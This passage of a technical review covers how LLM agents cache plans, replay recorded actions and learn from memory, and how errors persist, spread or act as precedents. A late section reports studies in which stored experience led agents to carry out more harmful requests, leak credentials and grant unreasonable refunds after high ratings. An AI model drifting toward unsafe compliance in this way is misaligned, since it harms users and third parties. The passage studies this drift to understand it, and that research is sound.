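A template is worth reusing only if the run that produced it was sound. Zhang and colleagues write that the system makes a template after a run with "correct outputs", but their detailed algorithm has no step that tests for this. The run ends when the planner gives a final answer, and the next lines build and store the template. In the experiments, GPT-4o graded the answers using reference answers, but an agent in real use has no reference answers. The algorithm for Li and colleagues' phone assistant also lacks such a test and stores each new plan as soon as the agent has carried it out.

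If a system stores every finished run, the planner's error rate carries over to the stored templates. Without a cache, GPT-4o got 9% of FinanceBench questions wrong, 17% of TabMWP and 62% of GAIA. Some of those wrong answers may have come from the actor misreading a figure rather than from a bad plan. A bad plan can also produce a right answer. A refund agent that never checks the delivery date will still give the right answer for a kettle that arrived five days ago, so even a perfect grader of answers would pass that run.

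Testing a new template on a second case with a known answer would catch some of these plans before the agent reuses them. The missing step has to matter in that second case, as with a kettle that arrived six weeks ago, so whoever chooses the case needs some idea of how the plan might fail.

### Checking that a recording can run again

Other systems store the actions themselves and repeat them, sometimes without using a model. *Good to Go* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, the LOOP Skill Engine, for tasks that recur on a schedule, such as logging the weather in Beijing every half hour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carries out the first run while the engine records every tool call. The engine then turns the recording into a script that fetches the current time and weather and adds them to the log.

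Unlike Agentic Plan Caching, LOOP tests the recording before storing it. The recording must contain at least one step and write at least one file. No tool result may contain an error word, and the run must not have used a file-editing tool that has to find an exact passage of old text. If the recording fails any test, the model keeps doing the task every time. If it passes them all, the script permanently replaces the model for that task. For a half-hourly task, this cuts monthly use from 720,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process and providers bill for) to 1,050. In the weather example, the average run time fell from 7.8 seconds to 0.9.

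A recording can pass the tests and still be wrong, because they establish only that it can run again. As with the stored refund verdict, the first run and all its replays are right or wrong together. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that if the first run is valid but poor, the engine stores it permanently, and they suggest re-recording from time to time.

The script can also freeze a judgment that should change from run to run. Wang and colleagues list health checks among the tasks that suit the engine. Suppose that on the first run the model reads a server's status report, judges that it looks fine, and writes "all services healthy" to a log. To build the script, the engine substitutes placeholders for dates, times, and any text in the log entry that matches an earlier tool result word for word. The verdict is the model's own wording, so it stays in the script as fixed text. If the disk is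 98% full a week later, the script will fetch the new report but still write "all services healthy" with the current time.

LOOP's fallback wouldn't help here, because it responds only to failures and this script runs without failing. The fallback is also weaker than Wang and colleagues' general description suggests. They say that LOOP returns to the model at every point of failure, but when a step fails during replay, the response they list is to log the error and try the same script again next time.

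They tested the engine by replaying one script 100 times, and it made the same tool calls in the same order every time. This confirms that the replay is consistent, but the script in the health-check example would pass the same test.

### Checking that the button is still there

Phone agents need a check when they act, because apps change their screens. *Beyond Training* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes MobiMem, a system that stores an agent's taps and text entries from earlier tasks. A flagship smartphone already uses its replay feature. A template separates fixed steps, such as opening the search page, from steps that depend on the request, such as typing a city. MobiMem replays a request-dependent step only if the value is the same as in an earlier task, and otherwise calls the model.

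Before each replayed action, MobiMem searches the phone's description of the current screen for an element with the right identifier, type and text, allowing for small differences. If it finds one, it replays the action. Otherwise, it discards the stored action, lets the model finish the task, and records what the model did instead.

Liu and colleagues gave the system 454 tasks of eight kinds, including hotel bookings, train tickets and food deliveries. It replayed an average of 77.3% of actions with templates written by people and 59.7% with templates written by a model. On a phone's own processor, tasks ran up to nine times faster.

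This check is good at catching a redesigned app but much worse at catching an action that still runs after it has stopped being appropriate. Suppose the last step of a stored hotel booking is to tap "Confirm". Last month's room came with free cancellation, but today's is non-refundable. The button has the same identifier and text, so the check passes and the agent books the room. A model deciding afresh might also have missed the word "non-refundable", but it would at least have received the screen as input.

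It is hard to say how often a replayed action is wrong. Liu and colleagues measured how many actions the system replayed and how much time that saved, but the reuse rate includes wrong replays as well as right ones. They measured success in a different mode, where the model reads a stored template as guidance and still chooses each action. On 116 Android tasks, this raised four models' success rates by 10.5% to 50.3% in relative terms. Stored procedures can therefore make an agent more reliable as well as faster, at least when the model still looks at the screen.

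### Checking against earlier runs, or against a rule

AgentRR, an earlier design from the same research group in Shanghai, has broader checks. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Get Experience from Practice*, propose that every stored procedure should come with "check functions", which can block an action during replay. They describe four kinds:

- Flow checks block steps that the procedure doesn't allow, such as a payment that the user hasn't confirmed.
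- Precondition checks confirm that earlier steps are complete, such as the required fields of a form.
- Parameter checks compare the values the agent is about to enter with those in the user's request.
- Safety checks enforce limits that must hold throughout, such as how many times a loop may run.

Users can write these checks as code, or a model can draft them from a description for the user to audit. Feng and colleagues want the checks much smaller than the agent's model, so a person can realistically review them. AgentRR also replays each recording once before summarizing it. As with LOOP's tests, this removes recordings that no longer work but keeps those that still run and do the wrong thing.

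In the AgentRR paper's example, an agent filling in an online form tries to enter the date after the gate number. The website would accept this, but the check blocks it because no valid recording shows the fields filled in that order. AgentRR therefore makes the opposite error from MobiMem, blocking some harmless actions because nobody has demonstrated them. That seems a reasonable tradeoff when the action is a payment.

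But a replay can resemble earlier runs and still be inappropriate. If the shop's recordings all look up the order, confirm the date and then issue the refund, AgentRR would stop a replay that skipped the date. It would allow a refund on a clearance kettle that followed the usual steps with the right order number, unless someone had written a check for clearance items. Feng and colleagues call the conflict between general procedures and safe ones a fundamental tension. They limit their prototype to repetitive tasks such as web forms, hotel reservations and online purchases. They give no error rates, so AgentRR is better evidence of what a check could cover than of how well it works.

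The open-source project Muscle Mem leaves developers to decide when a stored action is safe to replay. Erik (2025) introduced it in *Show HN*, a post on the forum Hacker News, as a way to record an agent's tool calls and replay them when the same task comes up again. Erik's company, Pig, had been building agents to operate old Windows software in fields such as health care and lending. According to the project's documentation, copied in hypermodern-dev's repository *Muscle Memory*, developers should consider, for each tool, which features of the environment show "whether or not it's safe to perform that action".

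The developer writes one short function to capture the relevant features of the environment and another to compare the current features with those from the recorded run. The engine can run this check before a tool call, after it, or both, and hands the task back to the agent if it finds something unexpected. Checking at every step matters because the environment can change halfway through a run. The documentation's deliberately trivial example lets a recorded greeting run again only within one second of the original. The engine also accepts tools with no check.

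For refunds, a developer could write a check that looks up the delivery date and whether the item was on clearance, then rejects any refund that breaks the shop's policy. It would stop the refunds for both the late kettle and the clearance kettle. But that check is most of the refund decision written as ordinary code, so the shop hardly needs a model for it. It is much harder to write a short function that decides whether a photo shows damage from shipping or from the customer dropping the kettle. Decisions like that are the main reason to use a model, so the checks are weakest where the agent's judgment matters most.

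### Agreement with a stronger model

A fresh model call can replace a hand-written check. In AgenticCache, Kim and colleagues' system for simulated robots, a robot acts on a stored next step immediately while a model reviews the choice in the background. Each entry is a pair of steps, such as grasping an object and then putting it in a container. Before using a pair, the cache compares the robot's situation with those in which the pair has occurred, using measures such as the number of objects held and rooms visited. It stores only the lowest and highest value of each measure, so a pair that occurred at steps 40 and 300 passes this test at step 170, even if it has never occurred near that step.

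Kim and colleagues tested how much the background review adds. On a benchmark where robots carry objects to a destination, a fixed cache with no review had an average success rate of 24%. When the model could both update the cache and replace an action under way, the rate was 70.7%. Replacing actions helped considerably more than updating the cache. The stored steps were often plausible but wrong for the current situation, for example because another robot had already taken the object.

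They also measured how often the cached actions were valid. They counted an action as correct if it matched what GPT-5 would have chosen in the same situation, and the score was the share of correct moments minus the share of wrong ones. With GPT-5 as the background model, the score reached about 0.52 after 3,000 frames of simulation, which means the robots did what GPT-5 would have done about 76% of the time (0.76 − 0.24 = 0.52).

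Like the error guarantees for semantic caches, this score measures agreement with a model, not correctness. Kim and colleagues report that robots asking GPT-5 for every decision succeeded 90% of the time, so GPT-5's own choices sometimes led to failure. The cached version disagreed with GPT-5 about a quarter of the time but succeeded 93% of the time. Many of the disagreements must have been harmless, since there is often more than one good order for fetching things.

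The cache also ranks each possible next step partly by how often the background model has confirmed it, so a mistake that the model makes consistently becomes more entrenched with every review. In a simulation, researchers can still check whether the objects arrived, but a shop has no such test for a refund decision.

### How a stored rule loses a condition

Researchers ran into this problem with reused decisions in the 1980s. *Chunking in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1986) examined the learning mechanism of Soar, a rule-based system meant as a general model of intelligence. When Soar had no rule that settled what to do next, it worked the problem out step by step, and the chunking mechanism stored the result as a new rule, or chunk. Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom write that chunks directly produce a result in situations "which once required problem-solving to determine". This is direct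 reuse in the sense used here, except that Soar used rules instead of a language model.

Soar built the conditions of each new rule from the facts that its reasoning had used. Some rules came out too general because the reasoning had also depended on something not among those facts. Suppose a system looks for a train, finds none, and decides to take the bus. The decision depends on there being no train, which is easy to leave out of a list of facts. The stored rule then recommends the bus even when there is a train. In the mid-1980s, Soar had no way to recover from such a rule after learning it.

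A template can lose a condition in much the same way when the system removes specifics from a request. Li and colleagues' assistant takes the cities and date out of a ticket request and stores the plan under the remaining words, "Book a ticket from to". The original plan, for a trip from Hefei to Beijing, compares flights with trains and has no step for passports or visas, which it didn't need because both cities are in China. A request for a ticket from Hefei to Tokyo leaves the same words, so it can match the same plan. The system removed the city names to make the plan reusable, but those names showed whether the trip needed a passport or visa step.

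In the Costco example, the definition of the ratio came from the question. Another question might define working capital differently and still produce the keyword "working capital ratio". Llama would receive the new definition and might adjust to it. But Zhang and colleagues instruct it to keep the template's line of inquiry and change only the details, which makes adjusting less likely.

A stored plan can also omit a condition because the condition was met. On Monday, the refund agent might open the order page, see that the kettle sold at full price, and reason that the clearance exclusion doesn't apply. This leads to no action, so the recorded steps don't include anything about clearance. The check appears only in the model's reasoning, which the first filter in Agentic Plan Caching discards. Soar at least derived its conditions from the reasoning behind a decision, whereas a template built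 only from the steps loses much of why the agent was allowed to take them.

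## How early errors persist and spread through agent memory

Unlike replaying a template, guided reuse gives the full model a chance to detect that an old decision was wrong. But in many agents that work this way, reuse forms a loop. The agent retrieves past runs that resemble the new task, the model imitates them, and the agent adds to its memory the new run, which it can retrieve for a later task.

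Suppose the refund agent approves a refund for a kettle on Monday without looking up the delivery date. On Thursday, it retrieves that run, copies the steps, and skips the date again. For the next request, it retrieves two matching runs, although Thursday's was only copied from Monday's. Deleting Monday's run at that point would leave the same error in Thursday's.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, call the tendency behind this loop "experience following": the more closely a new task resembles the one in a retrieved record, the more closely the agent's output resembles the recorded output. For an agent that writes code, they measured the resemblance between outputs with a plagiarism detector. Experience following helps when the record is right, but when it's wrong, the agent tends to copy the mistake. The agent can then pass the mistake on to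 later tasks by storing its own run, which they call "error propagation".

The loop can multiply an agent's error rate. Suppose an agent retrieves one random record for each task and stores every run. It errs 5% of the time after reading a correct record and 90% of the time after reading a wrong one. If e is the long-run share of wrong records, then e = 0.05 × (1 − e) + 0.9 × e, so e = 1/3. A third of the agent's decisions end up wrong, compared with 5% if every record were correct. If a judge keeps half of the wrong runs out of memory and admits all the correct ones, the error rate settles at about 9%. It settles at about 6% if the judge catches 80% of the wrong runs.

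Real agents retrieve similar records rather than random ones, so the errors would cluster in particular kinds of request. The judge's misses would probably cluster too if the judge shares the false beliefs that led to the errors.

### What an agent should store

Xiong and colleagues tested the loop on three agents, mostly using GPT-4o-mini. The first writes code to answer clinicians' questions about hospital records, and reads four past runs before each of 2,392 questions. The second predicts a car's path over the next three seconds in 2,000 recorded scenes, using one past run as an example. The third sorts 1,200 samples of network traffic into 34 categories, nearly all of them attacks, using three past runs as examples.

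Each agent started with 100 to 180 records in memory. The researchers compared adding nothing to that memory with three other rules: store every run, store the runs that an automatic judge approves, or store only the runs that match the known correct answer.

| What the agent stores | Health records, accuracy | Driving, success rate | Network traffic, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new (fixed memory) | 16.89% | 40.53% | 60.25% |
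| Every run | 13.04% | 32.48% | 60.00% |
| Runs an automatic judge approves | 31.35% | 37.03% | 60.67% |
| Runs that match the correct answer | 38.86% | 50.94% | 63.33% |

The health-records and driving agents performed worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing, while the network agent performed almost the same. Strictly selecting what to store improved all three.

In Xiong and colleagues' experiment, a program applied the strict rule by comparing each run with the benchmark's answer, although they present the rule as a stand-in for a human reviewer. A deployed agent has no such answer to check against, so the automatic judge is the realistic option. With that judge, the driving agent performed worse than it did with a fixed memory.

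The memory sizes suggest that the automatic judges were poor. For health records, the judge was only the agent's own signal that it considered the task complete. About 1,780 runs passed this check and were added to memory, but the agent answered only about 750 questions correctly, so at least 58% of the added runs were wrong. Accuracy still nearly doubled, perhaps because the judge mostly removed unfinished runs, and a finished run with a wrong answer can still show how to query the database. In the driving test, each example is a path, and a bad path contains little worth copying. At least 24% of the runs added there were failures, and performance fell.

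Xiong and colleagues reran the driving tests with the same retrieved records but put the correct path in each one, to see how much of the harm came from errors. The agent immediately performed better under every storage rule. Its advantage over the agent using its own records then grew when the agent stored everything or relied on the automatic judge, as expected if errors were propagating. The gap narrowed under strict selection, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own records than with the correct paths. Errors can also do harm without spreading through new records. The driving agent's success rate still dropped quickly when the researchers added random errors to its starting memory and let it store nothing new.

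### What an agent should forget

Deletion gives an agent another chance to remove a bad record. Xiong and colleagues tried two rules. One deletes records that the agent has used at most once (or never, for health records) in the last 200 to 300 tasks. The other deletes a record if, after about five retrievals, the average quality of the runs that used it is too low. They also tried combining the rules. The paper's formula deletes a record only if it meets both conditions, but memory ended up smaller than under either rule alone, so meeting one was probably enough.

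The table shows performance with strict selection and, in brackets, the number of records left at the end.

| Deletion rule | Health records | Driving | Network traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |
| Little used | 39.0% (302) | 50.9% (467) | 61.8% (148) |
| Poor results | 42.7% (784) | 51.8% (846) | 67.7% (755) |
| Combined | 42.9% (248) | 49.8% (323) | 63.5% (82) |

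The agents did about as well with a small fraction of the stored records, so most of them were unnecessary. Deleting records based on their results helped more. Xiong and colleagues found that this removed records that looked like a good match for new tasks but led to quite different outputs, a problem they call misaligned experience replay. In the refund case, one such record could be a run about a cracked kettle from a marketplace seller, which closely resembles many other requests but followed a different procedure.

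These gains also depended on access to the correct answers. When the automatic judge decided both what to store and what to delete, deleting records based on their results lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1% and the driving agent's success rate from 37.0% to 34.0%. The health-records agent gained less than a point. A judge that approves bad runs also gives high scores to the records used in those runs. And when an agent reads four records at once, a failure can't be traced to any one of them, so a sound record's score can fall because of the others.

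Case-based reasoning, a branch of AI popular in the 1990s, had similar trouble. Its systems solved a new problem by finding a similar old case and adapting the solution. Large collections of cases slowed the search, but simple deletion rules could remove cases that no others could replace. Researchers called the upkeep of these collections case-base maintenance. One method was to work out each case's coverage, the set of problems it can help solve, and delete a case only if other cases cover the same problems.

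Neither of Xiong and colleagues' rules checks whether memory still holds an example of each kind of request. The shop might get a request about a damaged gift, where the buyer and the recipient are different people, once in 500 requests. The rule against little-used records would delete the record of such a request long before the next one arrived, even if it was the only good example in memory.

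### Lessons go wrong more easily than runs

Many agents store lessons alongside or instead of runs. After a task, a model reads the record and writes a rule, summary or skill for next time. A lesson is shorter than a run and can apply to more tasks. But a run usually has only one label, success or failure, so the model has to guess which steps mattered and when they would matter again. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) found that a model can even turn bad luck into a rule.

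*When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that add such lessons to their memory without testing them. The lessons often helped with tasks like the original and did harm on tasks that looked similar but needed something else. Broad lessons did more harm than specific ones, and the errors built up as the agent added more lessons. Some of the harmful lessons became useful once the researchers narrowed the conditions for applying them.

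Combining several records can produce a claim that none of them supports. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one email offers an employee £15,000 in severance and another offers a colleague £25,000. The memory system summarizes these as a range of £15,000–£25,000 for European staff. When a third employee asks what to expect, the agent promises £20,000.

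Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, collected 355 cases in which an agent with memory failed a task that it had solved three times out of three without memory. A model compared each failed run with a successful one to find where they diverged, and traced 52% of the failures to a memory item that the agent had followed. The largest group, 20% of all failures, came from items that were wrong. In the rest of the failures traced to memory, the agent applied a valid item outside its scope, misused it, or overlooked a better one.

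The model did not link the remaining 48% to memory, and many of those may be due to chance. When Lee and colleagues reran the agent without memory, it failed 9.7% of the time on tasks that it usually solved. Without that comparison, researchers would blame memory for failures that would have happened anyway.

### When a deleted lesson comes back

Deleting a bad lesson may not get rid of it. Suppose the refund agent has a stored lesson to refund damaged goods as soon as it finds the order. It follows the lesson for a month and stores 200 runs in which it never checks the delivery date. If someone then notices the mistake and deletes the lesson, a model that later reads those runs for common patterns may well write it again.

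In error propagation, an agent retrieves an existing mistake from memory and copies it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a less direct process called error reproduction. A faulty lesson shapes the agent's runs, and the error re-enters a new lesson through those runs, even if the original is gone. To stop it, an operator would have to find the affected runs and any lessons already drawn from them. A simpler version can occur in agents that keep a single running summary. *KEEPER* (2026) describes wrong claims that survive each rewrite because the model works from the previous version, and calls this self-consistency bias.

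Wang and colleagues propose Anti-Persistence, a design that stores runs and their outcomes but never the lessons drawn from them. For each new task, the agent retrieves similar runs and either shows them to the model unchanged, extracts action patterns from the successes, writes a broader strategy from the successes, or writes warnings from the failures. It chooses based on how well each option did on up to ten similar tasks, with a small penalty for an extra model call and a bonus for options it has rarely tried. After the task, it discards any guidance it wrote.

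They compared this design with others over ten rounds. In each round, the agent worked through 50 training tasks and updated its memory, then took a test on separate tasks with its memory frozen. ALFWorld has household tasks in a text-based world, WebShop has shopping requests, and ScienceWorld has school science experiments. Reflexion, an earlier method, stores a model's written reflections on its attempts. The table shows the percentage of test tasks solved after the last round, averaged over three repetitions.

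| Model and benchmark | No memory | Runs | Lessons | Runs and lessons | Reflexion | Anti-Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 46.7 | 54.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 33.3 | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 45.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | 9.4 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 22.8 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4 | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 87.3 | 96.0 |
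| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0 | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 47.3 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 27.2 | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 33.9 | 52.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ALFWorld | 72.7 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 98.0 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 43.3 | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 50.0 | 53.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | 44.2 | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 44.5 | 54.1 |

Anti-Persistence averaged 59.9%, compared with 53.5% for storing runs and about 49% for either design that stored lessons. It lost only with Gemma, by 0.7 points to Reflexion on ALFWorld and by 2.2 points to storing both runs and lessons on ScienceWorld. Neither loss means much, because the gaps are small and the Anti-Persistence score on ScienceWorld varied by more than 2.2 points between repetitions. Still, they suggest that stored lessons hurt some models less than others. For Llama, adding lessons to the runs cut its ScienceWorld score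 from 20.0% to 7.2%, below its score with no memory.

Storing every run helped in all nine cells of Wang and colleagues' experiments but hurt two of Xiong and colleagues' three agents. This is probably because Wang and colleagues stored each run with its true outcome, so the agent could tell successes from failures. Anti-Persistence therefore depends on a reliable way to tell whether a run succeeded, as strict selection does.

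### Is error reproduction real?

These results support deleting lessons, but they don't establish that deleted errors come back. Wang and colleagues' direct evidence on that point is an association. They flagged a lesson as bad if test runs that retrieved it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than runs that didn't. They then traced which earlier lessons were in the prompt during the runs that produced each new lesson. In most of the six settings they examined, new lessons were more likely to be flagged if any of those earlier lessons had been flagged. The largest gap was 55 percentage points, for Llama on ALFWorld.

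Task difficulty could produce the same pattern. Agents retrieve lessons about hard tasks when they face hard tasks, so those lessons look bad even if they help. Any later lessons drawn from the same tasks look bad for the same reason. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and they do not report how many lessons were in each group.

The controlled tests provide stronger evidence, but on narrower questions. In one, the agent wrote guidance for each task, and the two versions differed only in whether it then stored or discarded that guidance. Discarding was better in all four settings, by 28.0 percentage points for Llama on ALFWorld and 12.3 on WebShop, and by 3.3 and 6.7 for Qwen. This is good evidence that storing lessons did harm, but the result would be the same if the agent simply kept rereading its bad lessons.

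In another test, Qwen attempted 30 tasks involving everyday apps. It solved 23% with no stored skills, 40% with correct ones and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. In this small test, wrong skills lowered the total by about one task, much less than the gain of about five from correct skills.

In a third test, GPT-5.5 reviewed each new lesson before the agent stored it. With Qwen on WebShop, this raised the success rate of lesson-only memory from 38.7% to 46.0%. That was still below the 56.0% achieved by Anti-Persistence, which writes fresh guidance for each task. Adding the approved lessons to Anti-Persistence as a permanent layer lowered its success rate to 44.0%.

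None of these tests checks whether an error in a deleted lesson reappears in a new one. A direct test would plant a recognizable mistake in a lesson, let the agent work with it, delete the lesson, and count how often the mistake reappears. Without that test, it is plausible that errors reproduce this way, but the evidence is only suggestive. Anti-Persistence wouldn't fully prevent it, because temporary guidance still shapes the runs that the agent stores.

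### Accurate memories can still make an agent less safe

An agent's memory can change its behavior even when every record in it describes a task that went well. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "misevolution" for cases where an agent's attempts to improve itself cause harm, and it studies memory as one of the ways this can happen.

A coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on ordinary software problems for three rounds and condensed its experience into strategies. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the strategies in its prompt and the model unchanged, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

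In a simulated customer-service job with a different model, the agent behaved safely for dozens of rounds, then abruptly got much worse by round 60, after it had granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating. Shao and colleagues ran only one simulation and tested the agent with just ten queries at a time, so the result shows that a sudden change can happen but is weak evidence of how often it does.

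Instructing the coding agent in the prompt to treat its memories as reference only and decide independently raised its refusal rate to 66.9%, still far below the initial rate.

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models experience from harmless tasks only, and all seven became more likely to carry out harmful requests. For GPT-4o working in a web browser, the share of harmful requests carried out rose from 37% to 51%. With extra instructions of the same length instead of the experience, the share was 38%, so the longer prompt wasn't the cause. Stored experience mostly describes how to get things done, and the researchers argue that this pushes the model toward acting when it should refuse. Adding records of past refusals made the agents safer but also led them to refuse some harmless requests.

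Harmless instructions can make agents less safe, even when human experts write them. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, gave five models harmless skills distilled from successful runs. Accuracy on ordinary tasks rose by 10.3 percentage points on average, but the share of runs with an unsafe action on harmful requests also rose by 10.3 points. Skills written by experts raised that share by 12.7 points. The distilled skills were less safe than the runs they came from, which is further evidence against distilling runs into lessons. A separate check on each action before the agent carried it out reduced unsafe actions by 24 to 46 points, and the agents kept some of their gain in accuracy.

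It's harder to show that the problem grows over time, because an agent's work changes too. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email agent on an Enron mailbox from the period before the company collapsed. Violations accumulated over the months, but they did so even for an agent with no memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive. The researchers therefore froze the agent's memory at different sizes and gave it the same 40 requests at each size. They counted only violations that the memoryless agent avoided and that they could trace to retrieved material.

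Violations still tended to rise as memory grew. In two simulated offices, the rate reached roughly 30–50% for several designs that search the whole memory, but mostly stayed at 10–20% for a design that favors recent records. The researchers chose requests that had caused trouble in a pilot, so the rates in normal use would be lower. The trend persisted when they shuffled the order of past interactions, which suggests that the amount of stored material matters more than its order. They also tested agents that work on a developer's computer, using models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. As memory filled with routine work, these agents exposed passwords and other credentials more often in all seven combinations of model and platform.

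Storing only successful runs to stop an agent from copying its errors could make the problem worse. *MemEvoBench* (2026) describes "success-only recall", where an agent underestimates a risk because its memory contains only the times when taking that risk turned out well. A refund agent whose memory contains only approvals that went smoothly has no example of a refund it should have refused.

### When memory helps anyway

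Memory is often worth having despite these errors. A memory of past runs and their outcomes raised the agent's success in all nine settings that Wang and colleagues tested. Lee and colleagues tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, on eight sets of tasks. Three established methods for storing lessons raised its average score from 79.5 to between 80.3 and 81.7, while the team's own system, WikiTrace, raised it to 90.2.

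WikiTrace links each stored lesson to the run it came from and to a short account of why that run succeeded or failed. The prompt instructs the agent to open the original run if a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failure. Under a stored rule for one household task, the job was done once an object sat beside a lit lamp, but the original run contradicted this, which an agent with only the rule could not discover. With the same lessons but no access to the runs, the average score was 87.0, so the lessons account for most of the improvement. Access to the runs also reduced failures from 6.5% to 4.5% on tasks that the agent usually solved without memory.

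Tang and colleagues check lessons earlier, before they enter memory. Their system writes each lesson with an explicit condition for using it, then tests it on three groups of tasks: some where it should help, some chosen to expose overgeneralization, and some that the agent already solves. It stores the lesson only if it helps enough in the first group and does little harm in the other two. Of the lessons that passed, 3.6% turned out to be harmful. Like strict selection, this method needs tasks whose results a program can check.

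The benefit also depends on how much of what an agent learns from one task applies to the next. With WikiTrace, Lee and colleagues' agent improved by 21 to 25 points on crafting problems from the game Minecraft, where recipes never change, so a recipe discovered in one run remains useful in later ones. The agent gained only 3 points on tasks that required unfamiliar apps.

The set closest to the refund agent's work simulates a retailer's customer service. The agent scored 86.8 with no memory and 88.2 with WikiTrace, a difference well within the variation between trials. The three established methods scored between 82.5 and 86.4, so on average the agent did slightly better without them. A real shop would also have to decide which runs count as successes. Customer ratings are the easiest signal to collect, but customers are likely to be pleased with refunds they shouldn't have received, and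 a high rating for such a refund preceded the collapse in Shao and colleagues' simulation.

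## How past decisions act as precedents

A precedent is a past case whose recorded outcome influences a later decision. In the experiments described so far, agents mostly used old runs to work out how to do a task. A shop's refund agent also has a written rule, which should decide each case regardless of earlier decisions. If the agent's prompt contains the rule and three similar past refunds, the refunds should only illustrate the rule. In practice, many models follow the recorded outcomes even when the rule is in the prompt.

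### Recorded outcomes can tip a close call

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, tested this influence using refund, warranty and claim requests. They paraphrased nine public policies, including those of Airbnb, eBay and Apple, as numbered criteria and wrote 310 requests. They kept the 65 that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved in one to three of four attempts, so every request was a close call for that model. For each request, they wrote six near-copies with a few facts changed, three that should be approved under the policy and three that should be denied. Three annotators judged 70 of these copies from the policy alone, and their consensus matched the intended answer every time.

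The model then decided the original request after being shown the policy and three of the copies, which were labeled APPROVE, labeled DENY or left unlabeled. The label effect is the change in the approval rate when the labels switch from DENY to APPROVE and the facts stay the same. The facts contrast is the change in that rate when unlabeled copies that deserved approval replace unlabeled copies that deserved denial.

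In one request, an Airbnb guest wants a refund because the hot water runs out after ten minutes. The policy covers advertised amenities that don't work but excludes minor inconveniences. When shown no past cases, DeepSeek approved the refund in three of six attempts. When shown three weaker complaints marked DENY, such as a shower head that sprays slightly to one side, it never approved the refund. When the same complaints were marked APPROVE, it approved the refund all six times. In one of those approvals, it gave the policy's amenity criterion as its reason, so a reviewer could easily conclude that DeepSeek had decided the case by applying the policy.

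The table shows DeepSeek's approval rate over all 65 requests. With no past cases, it was 51.5%.

| What the three past cases deserved | Labeled APPROVE | No label | Labeled DENY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 40.0% | 34.6% | 6.4% |
| Denial | 76.7% | 58.5% | 32.1% |

Switching the labels from DENY to APPROVE raised approvals by 33.6 points in the first row and 44.6 in the second, an average of 39.1 points.

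Most of this effect occurs because the past cases are near-copies of the new request. When Yao and colleagues instead used near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the label effect fell to 6.3 points, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. But a retrieval system is designed to find close matches. In another test, a keyword search chose three cases from a store of 780, and flipping every stored label moved DeepSeek's decisions 24.9 points toward the wrong labels. The shift was still 15.6 points when the store held no near-copies of the request.

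Instructions only partly reduced the label effect. Adding a sentence that past decisions may be wrong and that the written criteria determine the outcome lowered it from 39.0 to 21.8 points. Telling the model not to rely on recorded decisions lowered it to 29.1. Letting DeepSeek reason in writing before answering also helped, but in a test with six fictional policies it lowered the effect only from 55.1 to 37.5 points.

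### The facts of a past case pull the other way

Past cases can still affect decisions when an operator deletes the labels and shows only the facts. In the table's "No label" column, DeepSeek approved fewer requests next to cases that deserved approval than next to cases that deserved denial. In the Airbnb example, the stronger cases included a guest who had no hot water throughout a winter stay and another whose host canceled the day before check-in. After seeing these cases without labels, DeepSeek refused the new refund request in all six attempts and called that guest's short supply of hot water a minor inconvenience.

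Yao and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may use the stronger cases to identify what the new request lacks, or those cases may raise its standard for approval. The results fit both explanations. The contrast was about 25 points whether the annotators thought the new request should be approved or denied.

At least for DeepSeek on close calls, a mistaken precedent has far more influence than a correct one. When a past decision was right, its label and its facts push the model in opposite directions and largely cancel out. DeepSeek approved 40.0% of requests next to correct approvals and 32.1% next to correct denials, a gap of 8 points. When a past decision was wrong, both push the same way, and the gap was 70 points, with 76.7% of requests approved next to wrong approvals and 6.4% next to wrong denials.

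Six other models decided the same requests. Some of the original near-copies differed from the request on a separate criterion, so the researchers wrote a second set, changing only the criterion that made the request a close call. All figures are in percentage points.

| Model | Label effect, original copies | Label effect, second set | Facts contrast, original copies | Facts contrast, second set |
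|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | +51.9 | −23.8 | −12.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | +31.3 | −22.1 | −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | +23.1 | −27.2 | −31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4 | −3.6 | −19.0 | −40.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | +36.4 | −19.5 | −30.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8 | +2.3 | −12.8 | −25.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1 | −7.9 | −27.2 | −41.0 |

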